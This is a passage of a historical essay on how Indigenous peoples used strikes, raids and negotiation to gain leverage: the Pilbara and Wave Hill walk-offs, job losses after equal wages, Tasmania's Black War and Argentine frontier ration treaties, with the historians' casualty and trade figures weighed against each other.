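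Refusing work was difficult because cattle stations were remote, managers used violence against people who tried to leave, and police brought back runaways. The Second World War gave many Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory another employer. From 1942 the army and air force hired more Aboriginal workers than the cattle industry did, paid them in cash, and gave them the same food and shelter as white workers. In 1949 the Territory's Administrator complained that Aboriginal people would often no longer work without wages.

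The largest strike began on 1 May 1946 in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The Australian Trade Union Institute's *Remembering the Pilbara Strike, 1946-1949* reports that at least 800 workers walked off twelve stations, and that workers from 25 stations eventually joined. So that everyone would stop on the same day, one of the organizers, Dooley Bin Bin, drew calendars on the backs of jam jar labels and distributed them around the stations. The date was May Day and also the start of mustering and shearing, when the owners most needed workers. According to the socialist newspaper Red Flag, the strikers demanded at least 30 shillings a week, representatives of their own choosing and freedom of movement. They supported themselves by hunting, selling skins and mining surface minerals.

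The strike lasted three years. In 1949 police arrested 32 strikers who had gone to one station to get its remaining workers to join. The strikers then asked the Seamen's Union not to carry wool from Pilbara stations, and it agreed. A case study in the Commons Library reports that on the third day of the ban a government representative promised to meet the strikers' demands if the seamen lifted it. They did, but the government gradually went back on its promise.

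This is an example of Galtung's chain. The station owners had got through three shearing seasons with fewer Aboriginal workers, but they could not ship their wool without the seamen. Once the seamen returned to work, the strikers had no comparable way to enforce the bargain. Many never went back to the stations and lived by mining for themselves, which was perhaps the strike's most lasting gain.

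Smaller strikes also depended on how badly an employer needed workers. In *Aboriginal Labour and the Pastoral Industry in the Kimberley Division*, Smith (2003) found a significant labor shortage in the Kimberley, farther north in Western Australia, between 1960 and 1968. In those years workers at Mount Hart station walked off several times over unpaid wages and ill-treatment. In 1966 the manager followed one group with a rifle, brought them back and put a horse's bridle on one man as a punishment. Workers left again and stayed away until the station had a new manager in 1967. The historian Fiona Skyring describes the Mount Hart walk-offs in her chapter of *Indigenous Participation in Australian Economies II* (Fijn, Keen and colleagues, 2012).

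### Wave Hill

The Wave Hill strike followed a disappointing legal victory. In 1965 the North Australian Workers' Union asked the Commonwealth Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, which set minimum wages, to extend the Territory's cattle industry award to Aboriginal workers. An award is a legally binding scale of pay and conditions. The Commission agreed in March 1966 but delayed the change until December 1968. One reason for the delay, quoted in Collaborating for Indigenous Rights' *North Australian Workers Union test case*, was to let owners arrange workers' "replacement by white labour if necessary".

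In August 1966 Vincent Lingiari led a walk-off from Wave Hill, a station about 600 kilometers south of Darwin that belonged to the British company Vesteys. *The Wave Hill 'walk-off'* (National Archives of Australia) reports that 200 stockmen, house servants and family members took part, most of them Gurindji, while *Where were the Aborigines?* (Wootten, 2016) gives the number as eighty. The strikers wanted better pay. *Equal wages, 1963–66* (Collaborating for Indigenous Rights) mentions other grievances, including a diet of salt beef, damper (a plain bread), sugar and tea, and white stockmen who took advantage of Aboriginal women.

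The strike soon became a claim to the land, and the Gurindji set up camp on part of it at Daguragu. The first concession came a month after the walk-off, when employers and the union agreed on interim wages for the whole industry. The roughly 20 percent of Aboriginal workers whom employers judged as skilled as white stockmen would get equal pay, and those in the lowest grade would get a raise of about eight dollars a week. The Gurindji did not return to work, and in 1975, nine years after the walk-off, Prime Minister Gough Whitlam poured a handful of sand into Lingiari's hand and gave his people a lease over part of their country.

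### What followed equal wages

The station owners had told the Commission that they expected to close the station camps if they had to pay award rates to everyone. Wootten, one of their barristers, recalls that they considered 20 to 25 percent of their Aboriginal stockmen worth full wages. The union called no witnesses, Aboriginal or otherwise, to answer them.

The best figures on what happened to jobs come secondhand from *How to create unemployment* (1991), a polemic against minimum wages. It cites a report to the Western Australian government that counted 1,455 Aboriginal pastoral workers in the Kimberley in 1966 and 940 in 1971, a fall of 35 percent. A survey of 17 properties around Alice Springs found a fall of 32 percent, though the employers' association conducted it. The totals are uncertain, since Skyring gives 1,559 Aboriginal employees on Kimberley stations in 1968, more than the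 1966 count. For the Territory, Giese (1969), in *Employment and Economic Advancement for Aboriginals in the Northern Territory*, reported 1,282 Aboriginal employees on some 200 stations just before full award rates began. Giese, who worked for the government, expected employment to hold up, but it kept falling for decades.

Whole families left along with the workers. In January 1969, about a month after award rates began to apply in the Kimberley, most of the people of Christmas Creek station were away on their wet-season holiday. Wootten writes that staff from another station told them to get onto trailers, then left them without food by a rising river near Fitzroy Crossing. Christmas Creek told the authorities that it had dismissed them all and would call the police if they came back. According to Skyring, this first camp had more than 200 people, and 600 to 700 were there by 1971. Another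 600 camped at Halls Creek during one wet season. According to Services Australia's *Government restricts access to equal wages and payments*, federal officials then encouraged Aboriginal people to take a training allowance that disqualified them from unemployment benefit.

Wages are the most obvious explanation. In 1968 most Aboriginal men on Kimberley stations received between $6 and $20 a week, while the award, after deductions for food and lodging, came to about $30. Skyring calculates that underpaying 931 men saved the owners at least $581,000 a year. The law had raised Aboriginal workers' wages to what a white replacement would earn. Any owner who thought white workers even slightly more productive, or who didn't want to house a stockman's relatives, now had a reason to replace them. The owners' low opinion of their Aboriginal workers was self-serving, and former Kimberley stockmen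 remembered training the white men sent to manage them, but the owners decided whom to hire.

Castle and Hagan put more weight on machinery and date the decline in jobs to a wave of investment that began around 1959. In the four or five years before the 1965 hearing, Victoria River Downs spent about £800,000 on improvements and Brunette Downs about £750,000, much of it on fences, trap yards and bores that drew cattle to water. Easier mustering alone halved the demand for labor. By 1968, 76 percent of the cattle moved in the Territory went at least part of the way by road train, and the drovers had almost disappeared. Higher wages may have prompted some of this investment, because the legal minimum for Aboriginal workers more than doubled in 1959. But at about a sixth of the white basic wage, the new minimum seems too low to explain spending on that scale.

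*How to create unemployment* reports that white jobs rose in both the Kimberley and the Alice Springs area as Aboriginal jobs fell, which machines alone would not explain. A government committee under C.A. Gibb, which toured Territory stations and reported in 1971, found that owners were building fences and yards but also replacing Aboriginal workers with white ones. It also found the problem less severe in the north, where labor was scarcer. Both findings suggest that wages mattered. Machinery may also have contributed, since trucks and helicopters reduced the value of the local knowledge that had made Aboriginal stockmen hard to replace.

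In the Kimberley, owners were losing other subsidies at about the same time. In a talk at the National Museum of Australia, Skyring (2009) described how stations had been keeping their Aboriginal residents' old-age pensions, which came to $30,268 on one station between 1960 and 1966. Federal investigations in 1965 and 1966 made this harder. Elderly people who had brought in money became an expense, which helps explain why owners evicted families along with workers. The state also tripled land rents, but the increase took effect in July 1969, after the Christmas Creek eviction. Smith also cites falling beef prices and the concentration of ownership.

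An East Kimberley oral history listed by AustLit describes award wages as an excuse for evictions. It also records that many workers whom the stations wanted to keep chose to leave with their evicted relatives. The stations lost their stable workforce, and the owners had apparently needed these communities more than they realized.

Nobody has worked out what share of the lost jobs was due to equal wages. Castle and Hagan think a precise figure may be impossible, because people also moved for drought and other reasons. Machinery would probably have removed many of the jobs within a decade or two, and equal wages probably sped up the losses, with the greatest effect on Aboriginal workers. Whether the cause was wages or machinery, the owners needed these workers less and became less willing to have their families living on the stations.

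Workers kept the land and legal rights they had won even after the owners came to need their labor less. When the Gurindji received their lease, the cattle industry needed far fewer stockmen than in 1966, but unions, television coverage and a sympathetic government had helped them. The Yungngora people walked off Noonkanbah station in the Kimberley in 1971, and about 200 of them returned after a public fund bought the lease in 1976. A federal law passed that year let Aboriginal people claim traditional land in the Northern Territory, and by 1981 they held about 30 percent of the Territory. But the law did not let them claim land under pastoral lease, which included most cattle stations.

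## Small-group warfare in Tasmania

The settlers did not want palawa labor, so the palawa could not resist by withholding it. Instead, they used spears and clubs to make the land dangerous to occupy during the Black War of about 1824 to 1831. This kind of resistance works by increasing the colonizers' losses.

Colonists already outnumbered the palawa by 1824. Clements (2013), in the thesis *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land*, estimates that about 1,000 palawa lived in the eastern half of the island that year. The colony had 12,313 people, up from fewer than 2,000 in 1815, when only a few hundred lived in the interior.

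### Sheep, abduction and revenge

Sheep spread over the palawa hunting grounds in the early 1820s and created competition for grass and water, as the National Museum of Australia's *1830 A human hunt* notes. The shepherds and stockkeepers who came with them were mostly convicts or former convicts living in remote huts. According to Clements (2014), in *Reconciliation in Tasmania*, the colony had six white men for every white woman in the mid-1820s, and hardly any of the women lived on the frontier. Some of the men raided palawa camps at night, abducted women and girls, kept them in their huts to rape them, and killed some of them afterward. Palawa men came in daylight to kill the culprits, the dead men's neighbors attacked the nearest camp, and its survivors attacked more huts.

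Clements calls the invasion of the land the ultimate cause of the war and the abduction of women its main trigger. In *Noted works*, a review of his later book on the war, the historian Lyndall Ryan describes the growing flocks of sheep as a second trigger. The flocks seem to explain the timing better than abduction does. Sealers had been taking women from the coasts for about two decades without starting a general war, but the number of colonists on the hunting grounds grew in the 1820s. Still, abduction helps explain why the palawa at first went after particular men.

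Later, Aboriginal Tasmanians treated all colonists as enemies. They also raided more for flour, tea, sugar and blankets, because settlers had taken the land with the most game and hunting there had become dangerous. By then they were in nearly the same position as the weaker group in the worked example above, which fights despite poor odds because it would gain almost nothing from peace.

### Spears by day and muskets by night

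Palawa warriors attacked almost entirely by day because they feared evil spirits that moved about in the dark. The colonists attacked almost entirely by night, when they could locate a band by its campfires. They could rarely find one in daylight.

The main palawa weapons were wooden spears and the waddy, a club about 60 centimeters long that could also be thrown. A good spearman seldom missed at fifty yards, but the spears had no barbs and often only wounded, so attackers finished off many victims with waddies. Palawa had ready access to muskets, and some could shoot well, but they almost never fired on colonists. Spears were easier to replace. A band that lost its weapons in an ambush could cut new spears or collect some from a hidden store, but it had to get gunpowder from the colonists.

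A war party usually had ten to twenty men, who left the women and children in the hills nearby. They scouted targets before attacking. One party watched a cottage at Spring Hill for three days, waiting for its owner to go to work without his gun. Other parties lit fires in the bush to draw men away from a hut, or made a false attack and ran while a second group robbed the empty building. At Norfolk Plains in 1830, a third group used the distraction to kill more than a hundred sheep.

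By the end of the 1820s some bands were splitting up to attack several places at once, then scattering before the colonists could organize a large pursuit. On 13 March 1829 one band made at least five attacks just outside Launceston, the main northern town. A settler who gathered reports that day recorded four people killed and ten speared within about three hours.

Tongerlongeter, leader of the Oyster Bay nation in the southeast, was perhaps the most effective palawa commander. Colonists had abducted his first wife in a night ambush. According to Clements, in *The Tasmanian resistance fighter we should remember as a war hero*, Tongerlongeter's people and their allies from the Big River nation made 137 recorded attacks in 1828, 152 in 1829 and 204 in 1830. Over the whole war they killed at least 182 colonists, most of the colonial dead. *Clements Compendium* (Clements, 2021) lists the incidents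 in their territories, so other historians can check the counts.

The colonists usually attacked by climbing a hill before daybreak, looking for campfires, surrounding the sleeping band and shooting. One settler family's account describes fourteen men tracking a band after an attack on the South Esk River, probably in 1827. A scout tied socks over his feet so he could find the camp silently. At three in the morning the party fired small shot into the camp and rushed in, using their muskets as clubs. By daylight eleven palawa were dead, and only one had escaped.

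Most pursuits ended with nobody caught. The country was full of swamps, gullies and thick forest, and the soldiers had to carry heavy rations and pay for their own spare shoes. From late 1828 the government also sent out civilian "roving parties", mainly convicts working for shorter sentences, and rewarded them for time served rather than results. The parties that found a camp generally had a palawa guide.

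Ryan reads Clements as showing that the armed parties were extremely effective, since the number of palawa in the war zone fell from about 1,000 in 1826 to fewer than 200 in early 1830. That goes further than Clements's thesis, which reports very few recorded successes among hundreds of official expeditions. Clements says in his book, which Ryan quotes, that vigilantes almost certainly killed more palawa than the official pursuit parties did. But a patrol could do harm without catching anyone. Bands slept beside tiny fires in the cold, kept moving when they needed to rest, and sometimes abandoned their wounded, their old people and their infants.

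### Martial law and the Black Line

Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur wanted the raids stopped, but he also had to consider humanitarian opinion in London. A government notice of November 1826 allowed armed parties to drive hostile bands away by force, "treating them as open enemies". In November 1828 Arthur declared martial law, which gave legal cover to killings that vigilantes had long been carrying out. In February 1830 he offered £5 for every adult palawa captured alive and £2 for every child. The bounties did not prevent bloodshed, because he set no limit on how many people a party could kill while making a capture. Humphrey Howells received 1,000 acres for one captive after his party had killed at least two others.

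The raids increased anyway. In August 1830 the palawa made at least 47 attacks, and in September Arthur mobilized the colony for an operation called the Black Line. The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War* puts its strength at 550 soldiers and 1,650 settlers and convicts, together a tenth of the colonial population. They were to form a moving cordon across the southeast and drive the hostile bands over a narrow neck of land onto the Tasman Peninsula.

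The cordon broke almost at once. One officer's men lost formation within ten minutes of starting over a rugged hill, and he saw none of them again that day. Men got lost for days, went barefoot when their shoes fell apart, and fell ill from rotten rations. In late October, after a report that a band was trapped inside, Arthur halted the force in a thirty-mile arc, where it stayed for more than three weeks. Sentries fired at possums and at one another. One newspaper reported 700 palawa inside the cordon, but Clements thinks there were 20 to 30.

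Colonists captured two palawa and killed two during the Black Line, all in one ambush by Edward Walpole's party on 25 October. Arthur ended the campaign on 26 November. Clements (2011), in *Inside the Black Line*, estimates that it cost half of the colonial government's annual revenue. Palawa raiders made at least fifty attacks during the campaign, some on homes whose men were away serving in it.

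Historians disagree about whether the Line achieved anything. Ryan has argued elsewhere that it succeeded by driving the palawa out of the settled districts. Clements replies that Arthur's written order was to stop the palawa from escaping, and that they made several dozen attacks in the same districts in 1831. He is clearly right about the order. But by his own count, every attack from January to April 1831 took place in the north, so the Line, or the extra troops Arthur posted after it, may have given the southeast a few months without attacks.

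Tongerlongeter's people headed for the Central Plateau after the Line. On the way, colonists attacked their camp by moonlight, killed five of them and nearly severed his arm with a musket ball. His companions cut off what remained below the elbow, ground the bone smooth and burned the end to stop the bleeding. He led them for another year, but their recorded attacks fell to 57.

### Robinson's mission

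In 1829 George Augustus Robinson, a Hobart builder with strong religious convictions, took charge of a government ration station for the palawa on Bruny Island. Respiratory disease killed about two-thirds of the palawa there within six months. He recruited survivors and other palawa as envoys and set out in January 1830 to make peace with the remaining bands. Thirteen people surrendered to him that November, while the Line was failing farther south.

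Robinson relied on the envoys to find the bands, negotiate with them and keep him alive. The envoys went because the mission gave them food, a chance to hunt and safety from night attacks. They did not want to meet Tongerlongeter's people, who were their enemies, and for almost three months in late 1831 they led Robinson around the middle of the island on false trails.

The meeting finally took place on 31 December 1831. Tongerlongeter had 26 people left, and they agreed to stop fighting. A week later they walked into Hobart with their spears and met Arthur, whose officials kept no record of what he promised them. Ten days after that they sailed for Flinders Island in Bass Strait, north of Tasmania.

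Historians dispute what the palawa had agreed to. Henry Reynolds argued in 1995 that they had accepted a verbal treaty under which the government would respect their customs, supply them with food and shelter, and let them return to their country when the violence was over. Robinson's journal for 27 August 1831 supports the last term. He wrote that he kept assuring a chief and his people "that they are to remain in their own country". Ryan describes a verbal treaty between the governor and Mannalargenna, a famous warrior who became one of Robinson's envoys. In her account, Mannalargenna agreed to leave Tasmania for an island refuge, and the government took on a duty to care for his people.

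In August 1831 Robinson promised palawa that they could keep their country. This contradicted the policy of the government that employed him, which had decided after the Line failed to send all captured palawa to Bass Strait. Clements finds considerable evidence that Robinson made the same promises in all his negotiations, but thinks nobody can tell whether the palawa demanded these terms or merely accepted them. It is also uncertain how much Arthur knew about the promises. By 1838 Robinson was claiming that he had guaranteed only occasional summer visits, "as far as practicable".

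This was a severe commitment problem. The palawa could have punished a broken promise only by raiding again, which they could not do from an island.

The colony eventually exiled 244 palawa to Flinders Island. Tongerlongeter's baby son, the last child of the Oyster Bay and Big River survivors, died soon after landing. During Tongerlongeter's five years there, the settlement had four births and well over 100 deaths, mostly from influenza. In March 1837 he demanded that Robinson let them leave, and asked, "What, do you mean to stay till all the black men are dead?" He died that June.

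Aboriginal Tasmanians nevertheless survived as a people. Many of today's families descend from palawa women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, and others from women who had children with colonists on the main island. When Clements wrote about Tongerlongeter in 2021, Aboriginal community groups and elders were planning a memorial in Hobart to the war.

### The number of dead

The casualty figures for colonists are fairly firm. Clements gives 219 killed and 218 wounded, while the article in The Conversation has 223 and 226. Estimates of palawa deaths vary much more.

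| Palawa deaths | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 110 | Keith Windschuttle's ratio of one palawa killed for every two colonists, applied to 219 colonists |
| At least 306 | Killings for which Clements found specific evidence |
| Over 600 | Clements's estimate of all killings by colonists, as Ryan reports it |
| About 800 | Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's estimate, at four palawa for every European |
| About 900 | Clements's 1,000 eastern palawa in 1824 minus about 100 survivors, whatever the cause of death |

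The figure of 306 is a minimum. Colonists did much of their killing at night in remote places, where often nobody left alive was likely to report it, and most of the colony's military records are missing. The Conversation suggests that the true number might not be much more than double that.

The figure of 900 depends on an educated guess about the population in 1824. Clements assumed that there were at least forty eastern bands of about fifty people before colonization, allowed for the loss of half of them by 1824, and checked the result against reported sightings. He attributes most of the later deaths to violence because he found very little evidence of epidemics in the east during the 1820s. However, colonists would have missed many deaths in the bush, and Byard and Maxwell-Stewart give lung disease and hunger a much larger role. Their larger starting population allows for both heavy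 losses from disease and 800 violent deaths. If Clements's 1824 population of 1,000 is correct but he underestimates disease, the number killed was probably nearer to 600 than to 900. Honest History's *The Black War*, a summary of his book, gives 1,000 violent deaths, which is more than his thesis allows for all causes.

### Windschuttle's challenge

In *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), Windschuttle denied that there had been a war. In Ryan's summary, Windschuttle described the raiders as bandits who wanted plunder, said that the palawa had no concept of owning land, and accused historians such as Ryan and Reynolds of wildly exaggerating massacres. He also argued that people with political aims would have told the colonists what they wanted.

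James Boyce and other Tasmanian historians replied that Windschuttle had dismissed key evidence of well-known massacres because it didn't suit his case. Boyce added that Windschuttle had trusted an official archive which, in Boyce's view, the government had compiled to justify martial law. Clements credits Windschuttle with asking for a dispassionate treatment of the evidence but says he failed to provide one. Clements also criticizes the other side, whose sympathy has tended to make the palawa look helpless.

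The 306 documented killings are almost three times the number Windschuttle's ratio implies. His account of the raids as theft fits many of the later ones, when hungry people were looking for food. It fits the burning of crops and the slaughter of whole flocks less well, since according to Ryan the palawa did not eat mutton.

His point about unstated aims matters for leverage, whatever the raiders' motives, because a threat changes an opponent's behavior only if the opponent knows how to make it stop. Clements answers that the palawa could not have known that they could negotiate with the government. That is a good defense of the palawa, but not knowing this also weakened their position. Until Robinson's envoys reached the fighting bands, the palawa had no safe way to state terms, and many colonists concluded that the raids would end only when the palawa were gone.

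### What the raids gained

The palawa killed or wounded between 3 and 6 percent of frontier colonists, depending on who counts as living on the frontier. Settlers turned their houses into small forts, convicts refused to work alone or unarmed, and some families abandoned their farms. The failure of the Line also made Robinson's approach more attractive, and Arthur backed him despite widespread ridicule. Arthur, who governed more than 20,000 colonists, ended up receiving 26 palawa as a party to a peace. Their reputation gave them more bargaining power than their numbers did, because the colonists had for years overestimated how many palawa they were fighting.

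Aboriginal Tasmanians got no land back, partly because most of the colonists they killed had little say in the colony. More than three-quarters of the colonial casualties were single male convicts or former convicts, and ships kept bringing more convicts. Landowners lost sheep, crops and buildings but generally kept their land grants.

The palawa also fought hardest when they had the fewest people. In the east, they made about 20 attacks in 1824, when there were about 1,000 of them, and 250 in 1830, when there were about 200. An all-out war before 1815 would have been much more likely to succeed, but few colonists lived in the interior then and the palawa had little reason to start one. Their bands were also divided by language and old enmities. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, such divisions left Aboriginal peoples with too few people to attack the main colonial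 settlements.

Resistance arguably hastened removal. Newspapers had called for removal since 1826, and as the raids grew worse, frontier opinion shifted towards extermination. A settler at Jericho told an official inquiry in 1830 that the only remedy was "total annihilation". The government gave up on coexistence after the Line failed. Even then, Chief Justice John Pedder argued that the two peoples could live together if British representatives lived among the bands, but the rest of Arthur's council disagreed. Clements thinks the idea had become unworkable by then.

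But palawa who did not fight fared no better. The Bruny Islanders accepted government rations and most of them died within months. Robinson later removed the peoples of the west coast, where few colonists had settled. In the east, fear of raids probably kept settlers out of some exposed districts for a few seasons, although nobody has measured how much land this protected. The raids probably also brought forward the exile of the survivors. Arthur later called the lack of a treaty "a great oversight", and Clements thinks the war helped persuade Britain to make one in New Zealand in 1840.

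## Raids and ration treaties on the Argentine frontier

Raiding gained Indigenous peoples far more in Argentina than in Tasmania. From the 1820s until about 1880, with interruptions, Argentine governments gave the peoples of the pampas and northern Patagonia livestock and other goods in return for peace. Delrio (2017), in *¿A qué se llama la 'conquista del desierto'?*, finds that the frontier did not change substantially between 1810 and 1880, apart from some shifts in the south of Buenos Aires province.

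Pérez Zavala's *La política interétnica de los ranqueles* names the salineros, the Ranquels and the manzaneros as the main Indigenous groupings after 1850. The salineros held Salinas Grandes, a district of salt flats and pasture on the cattle trails west of Buenos Aires. The Ranquels lived in the central pampa, and the manzaneros lived in the apple country below the Andes, in what is now southern Neuquén.

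Calfucurá, who led the salineros, was a Mapuche trader and raider from Chile. In the 1830s he killed the chiefs who controlled Salinas Grandes and made peace with Juan Manuel de Rosas, the governor of Buenos Aires. His followers could leave him whenever they liked, though later writers called his domain an empire. In 1864 he asked President Bartolomé Mitre not to blame him for every theft, since his people camped leagues apart and he had no barracks for holding thieves.

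These peoples had horses, a vast dry plain to retreat into, and relatives across the Andes who could send warriors. They also faced a divided enemy. Buenos Aires fought the other Argentine provinces on and off through the 1850s, and both sides wanted Indigenous lancers. In 1854 Calfucurá made a treaty with Justo José de Urquiza, who led the other provinces, and then raided Buenos Aires with his approval. From 1865 to 1870 a war against Paraguay kept much of the national army away from the frontier.

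### Horses, cattle and captives

A malón was normally a raid for property. Riders slipped between the forts, rounded up animals, seized captives and tried to get away without a fight. The Mapuche had a different word, *weichán*, for war in defense of territory, and some of the largest attacks were part of this kind of war. Small raids often failed. Santiago Avendaño, who spent years as a captive among the Ranquels, remembered that most men came home with nothing and asked the luckier ones for a share.

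Some of the cattle went over the Andes to southern Chile, where Valdivia and Concepción exported cattle products to Peru and Ecuador. When landowners in central Chile turned to wheat for California and Australia, they had less room for cattle and bought more from the pampas. De Jong's *Entre el malón, el comercio y la diplomacia* (2015) reports that Chile exempted this Indigenous trade from customs duties until at least 1873. Mapuche traders brought textiles, flour, lances and silver ornaments east and took animals home.

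Nobody knows how large the trade was. Álvaro Barros, an Argentine frontier commander, claimed that raiders stole 150,000 animals a year. Manuel Olascoaga put the number crossing the Andes at 200,000 a year, while Julio Argentino Roca, who later became war minister, estimated in 1876 that 40,000 a year were sold in Chile. De Jong reports that the first counts from frontier records point to much smaller numbers. Foerster and Vezub (2011), in *Malón, ración y nación en las pampas*, add that many of the animals that reached Chile came from government rations, or from ranchers in western Argentina who sent them through Indigenous middlemen, rather than from raids.

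Captives were mostly women and children. They worked in the camps, married into Indigenous families or waited for ransom, and chiefs could trade them in negotiations. In 1874 the chief Ñancucheo exchanged one Chilean captive for a hundred cows at Carmen de Patagones, a town near the mouth of the Río Negro.

### What the governments paid

Rosas turned the custom of giving visiting chiefs presents into a regular budget item, the *negocio pacífico de indios* (peaceful Indian business). "Friendly Indians" settled at the frontier and served under its commanders. "Allied Indians" such as Calfucurá's people kept their own territory and promised not to raid and to stop others from raiding. Both groups received animals and *vicios* (small luxuries) such as tobacco, sugar, brandy and yerba mate.

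| Recipient | Date | Animals promised or issued | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calfucurá, under Rosas | 1840s | 2,000 horses and cattle a month | 24,000 |
| Calfucurá, under Mitre | 1863 | 2,000 mares a quarter | 8,000 |
| Catriel's people, at Azul | 1873 | 2,000 cattle a quarter, plus some horses | At least 8,000 |
| About twenty chiefs, at Patagones | 1874–76 | 9,827 cattle and 4,650 horses in three years | About 4,800 |
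| Sayhueque, leader of the manzaneros | 1877 | 2,000 animals every six months | 4,000 |

The first figure comes from Avendaño and is the least reliable. In some accounts, Calfucurá received 2,000 animals a year, not a month. The Patagones figures are the most reliable, since Foerster and Vezub added them up from the garrison's copybooks. But if Sayhueque received 4,000 animals a year there, the other chiefs shared only about 800. Either the books are incomplete or the government delivered less than it promised.

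The same copybooks record seven losses to raiders or kidnappers, totaling perhaps 600 cattle and 1,900 mares, even including 1877 and 1878, when rations had stopped. Rations at Patagones therefore supplied several times as many animals as theft did. That doesn't hold for the whole frontier, because the chiefs who dealt with Patagones were the most peaceful.

Rations also made chiefs powerful. Calfucurá's subordinate chiefs took turns collecting the monthly herd, and visitors from Chile collected it in his name on condition that they hid where they came from. Whole families crossed the mountains to join him. Sayhueque bought animals on credit from merchants in Patagones and repaid the merchants from his next ration, so they had good reason to want his rations delivered. Leading townspeople petitioned the government to give him more.

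### How raids and rations worked together

An official reported in 1849 that Calfucurá saw no need to be grateful for the rations, because he considered them rent for land the settlers had occupied. Chacayal, Sayhueque's father-in-law, called them a very small payment for all that the whites were taking. Barros complained that the rations turned Argentines "from conquerors into tributaries".

All of them understood that the government paid to avoid a malón, or raid. Raids had won concessions before. Colonial officials cut off trade around 1780, Indigenous forces attacked the Buenos Aires frontier for several years, and a long peace with open trade began in 1790.

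After Rosas fell in 1852, Buenos Aires stopped giving rations to Indigenous groups and advanced into their land. Calfucurá assembled a coalition of salineros, Ranquels, Catriel's people and others. Its raids, especially those of 1855, are often credited with pushing settlement back behind the pre-Rosas frontier line. In 1856 Buenos Aires went back to offering treaties.

De Jong (2009), in *Armado y desarmado de una confederación*, describes two similar confrontations in the 1860s. In 1866 a frontier commander accused Calfucurá of raiding, withheld his rations and detained the men sent to collect them. Calfucurá attacked Tres Arroyos and announced that his brother Reuquecurá was coming from the Andes with 3,000 warriors, though later documents give the number as 1,500. In October the government signed treaties with both brothers. Two years later President Mitre ordered troops to Choele Choel,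 an island in the Río Negro on the cattle route to Chile. Calfucurá threatened war with 3,500 lancers, and the next president, Domingo Sarmiento, withdrew the troops. The Paraguayan war probably influenced the withdrawal as much as the threat did, since the government had few soldiers to spare.

The palawa had lacked a safe way to tell the colonists what would end the raids. Calfucurá employed secretaries and wrote to presidents, generals and frontier commanders, so they knew he wanted rations on time and no new forts. He used raids to press these demands, and for about twenty years after Rosas fell, the government often decided that meeting them was better than facing more raids.

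### Separate treaties

The rations also gave the government a way to break up the coalition. Once Buenos Aires started offering treaties again, Catriel's people left the coalition in 1856, and the chief Yanquetruz signed at Patagones in 1857. Coliqueo, Calfucurá's second-in-command, moved to the frontier in 1861. Others followed through the 1860s, and some complained that Calfucurá kept too much of the ration. De Jong rightly warns against treating all of these moves as surrender. Several of these chiefs wanted to found a town on the frontier and expected to keep running their own affairs there.

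Still, each separate treaty gave a chief something to lose by helping his neighbors. An 1865 treaty required the Ranquels to treat Calfucurá as an enemy, although it lasted only a few months. In 1870 Calfucurá asked the southern chiefs to join him in a war. George Musters, an English traveler who attended the assemblies, recorded that they decided yearly rations were worth more than plunder and agreed to defend Patagones against Calfucurá if he crossed the Río Negro.

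This was sensible for any one chief, but together the chiefs were giving up the ability to fight jointly in exchange for payments that the government could stop once it felt strong enough. Some officers already planned to do that. In 1870 the Bahía Blanca command encouraged Calfucurá to renew his treaty, partly to gain time to gather men and information for an attack on his camps. According to Delrio, the government also began during the 1870s to treat its agreements with Indigenous peoples as internal contracts with "tribes" rather than as international treaties.

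### The offensive of 1872

The army came back from Paraguay in 1870 and began attacking even friendly Indians. At Bahía Blanca it killed more than seventy of Chief Cañumil's men. Near Azul it helped Cipriano Catriel, the new leader of Catriel's people, subdue neighboring chiefs and take their herds. Calfucurá launched his last great offensive in March 1872, when troops again occupied Choele Choel.

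Calfucurá led fewer than the 6,000 warriors usually attributed to him in the 1872 invasion. Colonel Boerr, who reported on the invasion at the time, listed 3,500: 1,000 salineros, 1,000 men from Chile and the Río Negro, 1,000 with Reuquecurá and 500 Ranquels. As an officer facing them, he had little reason to undercount. The usual account puts the losses at 300 settlers killed and 200,000 cattle taken.

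The cattle figure is very hard to believe. It equals Olascoaga's estimate of the trade to Chile for an entire year, which was already far too high. Each of the 3,500 riders would have had to drive 57 animals across open country with the army close behind. The figure of 300 deaths can't be checked this way, and without a list of victims it is best treated as a rumor that might be true.

The battle took place at San Carlos, in the west of Buenos Aires province. The national troops were outnumbered but won because of their Indigenous allies. Catriel brought 800 men and Coliqueo 250, and other friendly chiefs sent lancers. These groups fought for the government even though they had already begun to lose rations and suffer army reprisals. Calfucurá died in 1873 while trying to call a general assembly to agree on terms for a joint treaty.

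The raids continued after Calfucurá's defeat at San Carlos in 1872. His son Manuel Namuncurá demanded larger rations than his father had received and promised less in return. In a letter read aloud in Congress, he reminded the commander at Bahía Blanca that Argentina had disputes with Brazil and Chile and might need his friendship. In December 1875 salineros, Ranquels and Catriel's people attacked together around Tres Arroyos. Catriel's lancers had helped defeat Calfucurá at San Carlos, and his people changed sides too late. The attack was the most important of the raids from 1860 to 1875 that the historian Guido Cordero analyzed, according to Pérez Clavero (2023), *Reseña del libro de Guido Cordero. Malón y política*.

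### Alsina's trench and Roca's columns

Adolfo Alsina, the war minister, answered in 1876 by moving the frontier west. He built a double line of forts and began a trench along the outer edge, and his men dug about 370 kilometers of it. A rider could cross the trench, but a party driving thousands of cattle had to stop and fill part of it in, which gave the garrisons time to catch up.

The land behind the new line mattered more than the trench because it included Carhué, where the salineros wintered their horses. Without fat horses, they could neither raid far nor escape quickly. Namuncurá begged the archbishop of Buenos Aires to stop the occupation, calling Carhué the only country his people could work. In 1877, as the salineros were losing the ability to raid, the government stopped the Patagones rations, which had been the main peaceful source of animals for people there.

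Roca, then a frontier commander in Córdoba, thought Alsina's plan too defensive. He argued that forts pushed far into the plains would be hard to support, and that the army should instead attack from its existing posts as far as the Río Negro. In an October 1875 letter quoted by Pompeu (2022) in *"Questão de índios" e "questão de fronteiras"*, Roca called offensive war the best way to finish with the Indians, "either extinguishing them or driving them to the other side" of the river. He doubted that buying the land, as the United States had done with many tribes, would work in Argentina. In 1877 he sent a young officer, Miguel Malarin, to Washington to study how the US Army fought Indians.

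Alsina died at the end of 1877, and Roca took his place. In the second half of 1878, small mounted columns went out from the forts and attacked camps, capturing warriors, families and herds. By the end of the year they had also captured the independent chief Pincén and the Ranquel leader Epumer. The famous march followed in April 1879, when about 6,000 men set out in five divisions. Roca reached the Río Negro in late May without fighting a large battle.

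A malón had depended on the raiders' being able to ride home to a place the army couldn't reach. The columns removed that safety, and they attacked women, children and horses that a war party would normally have left behind. Several other changes made this possible:

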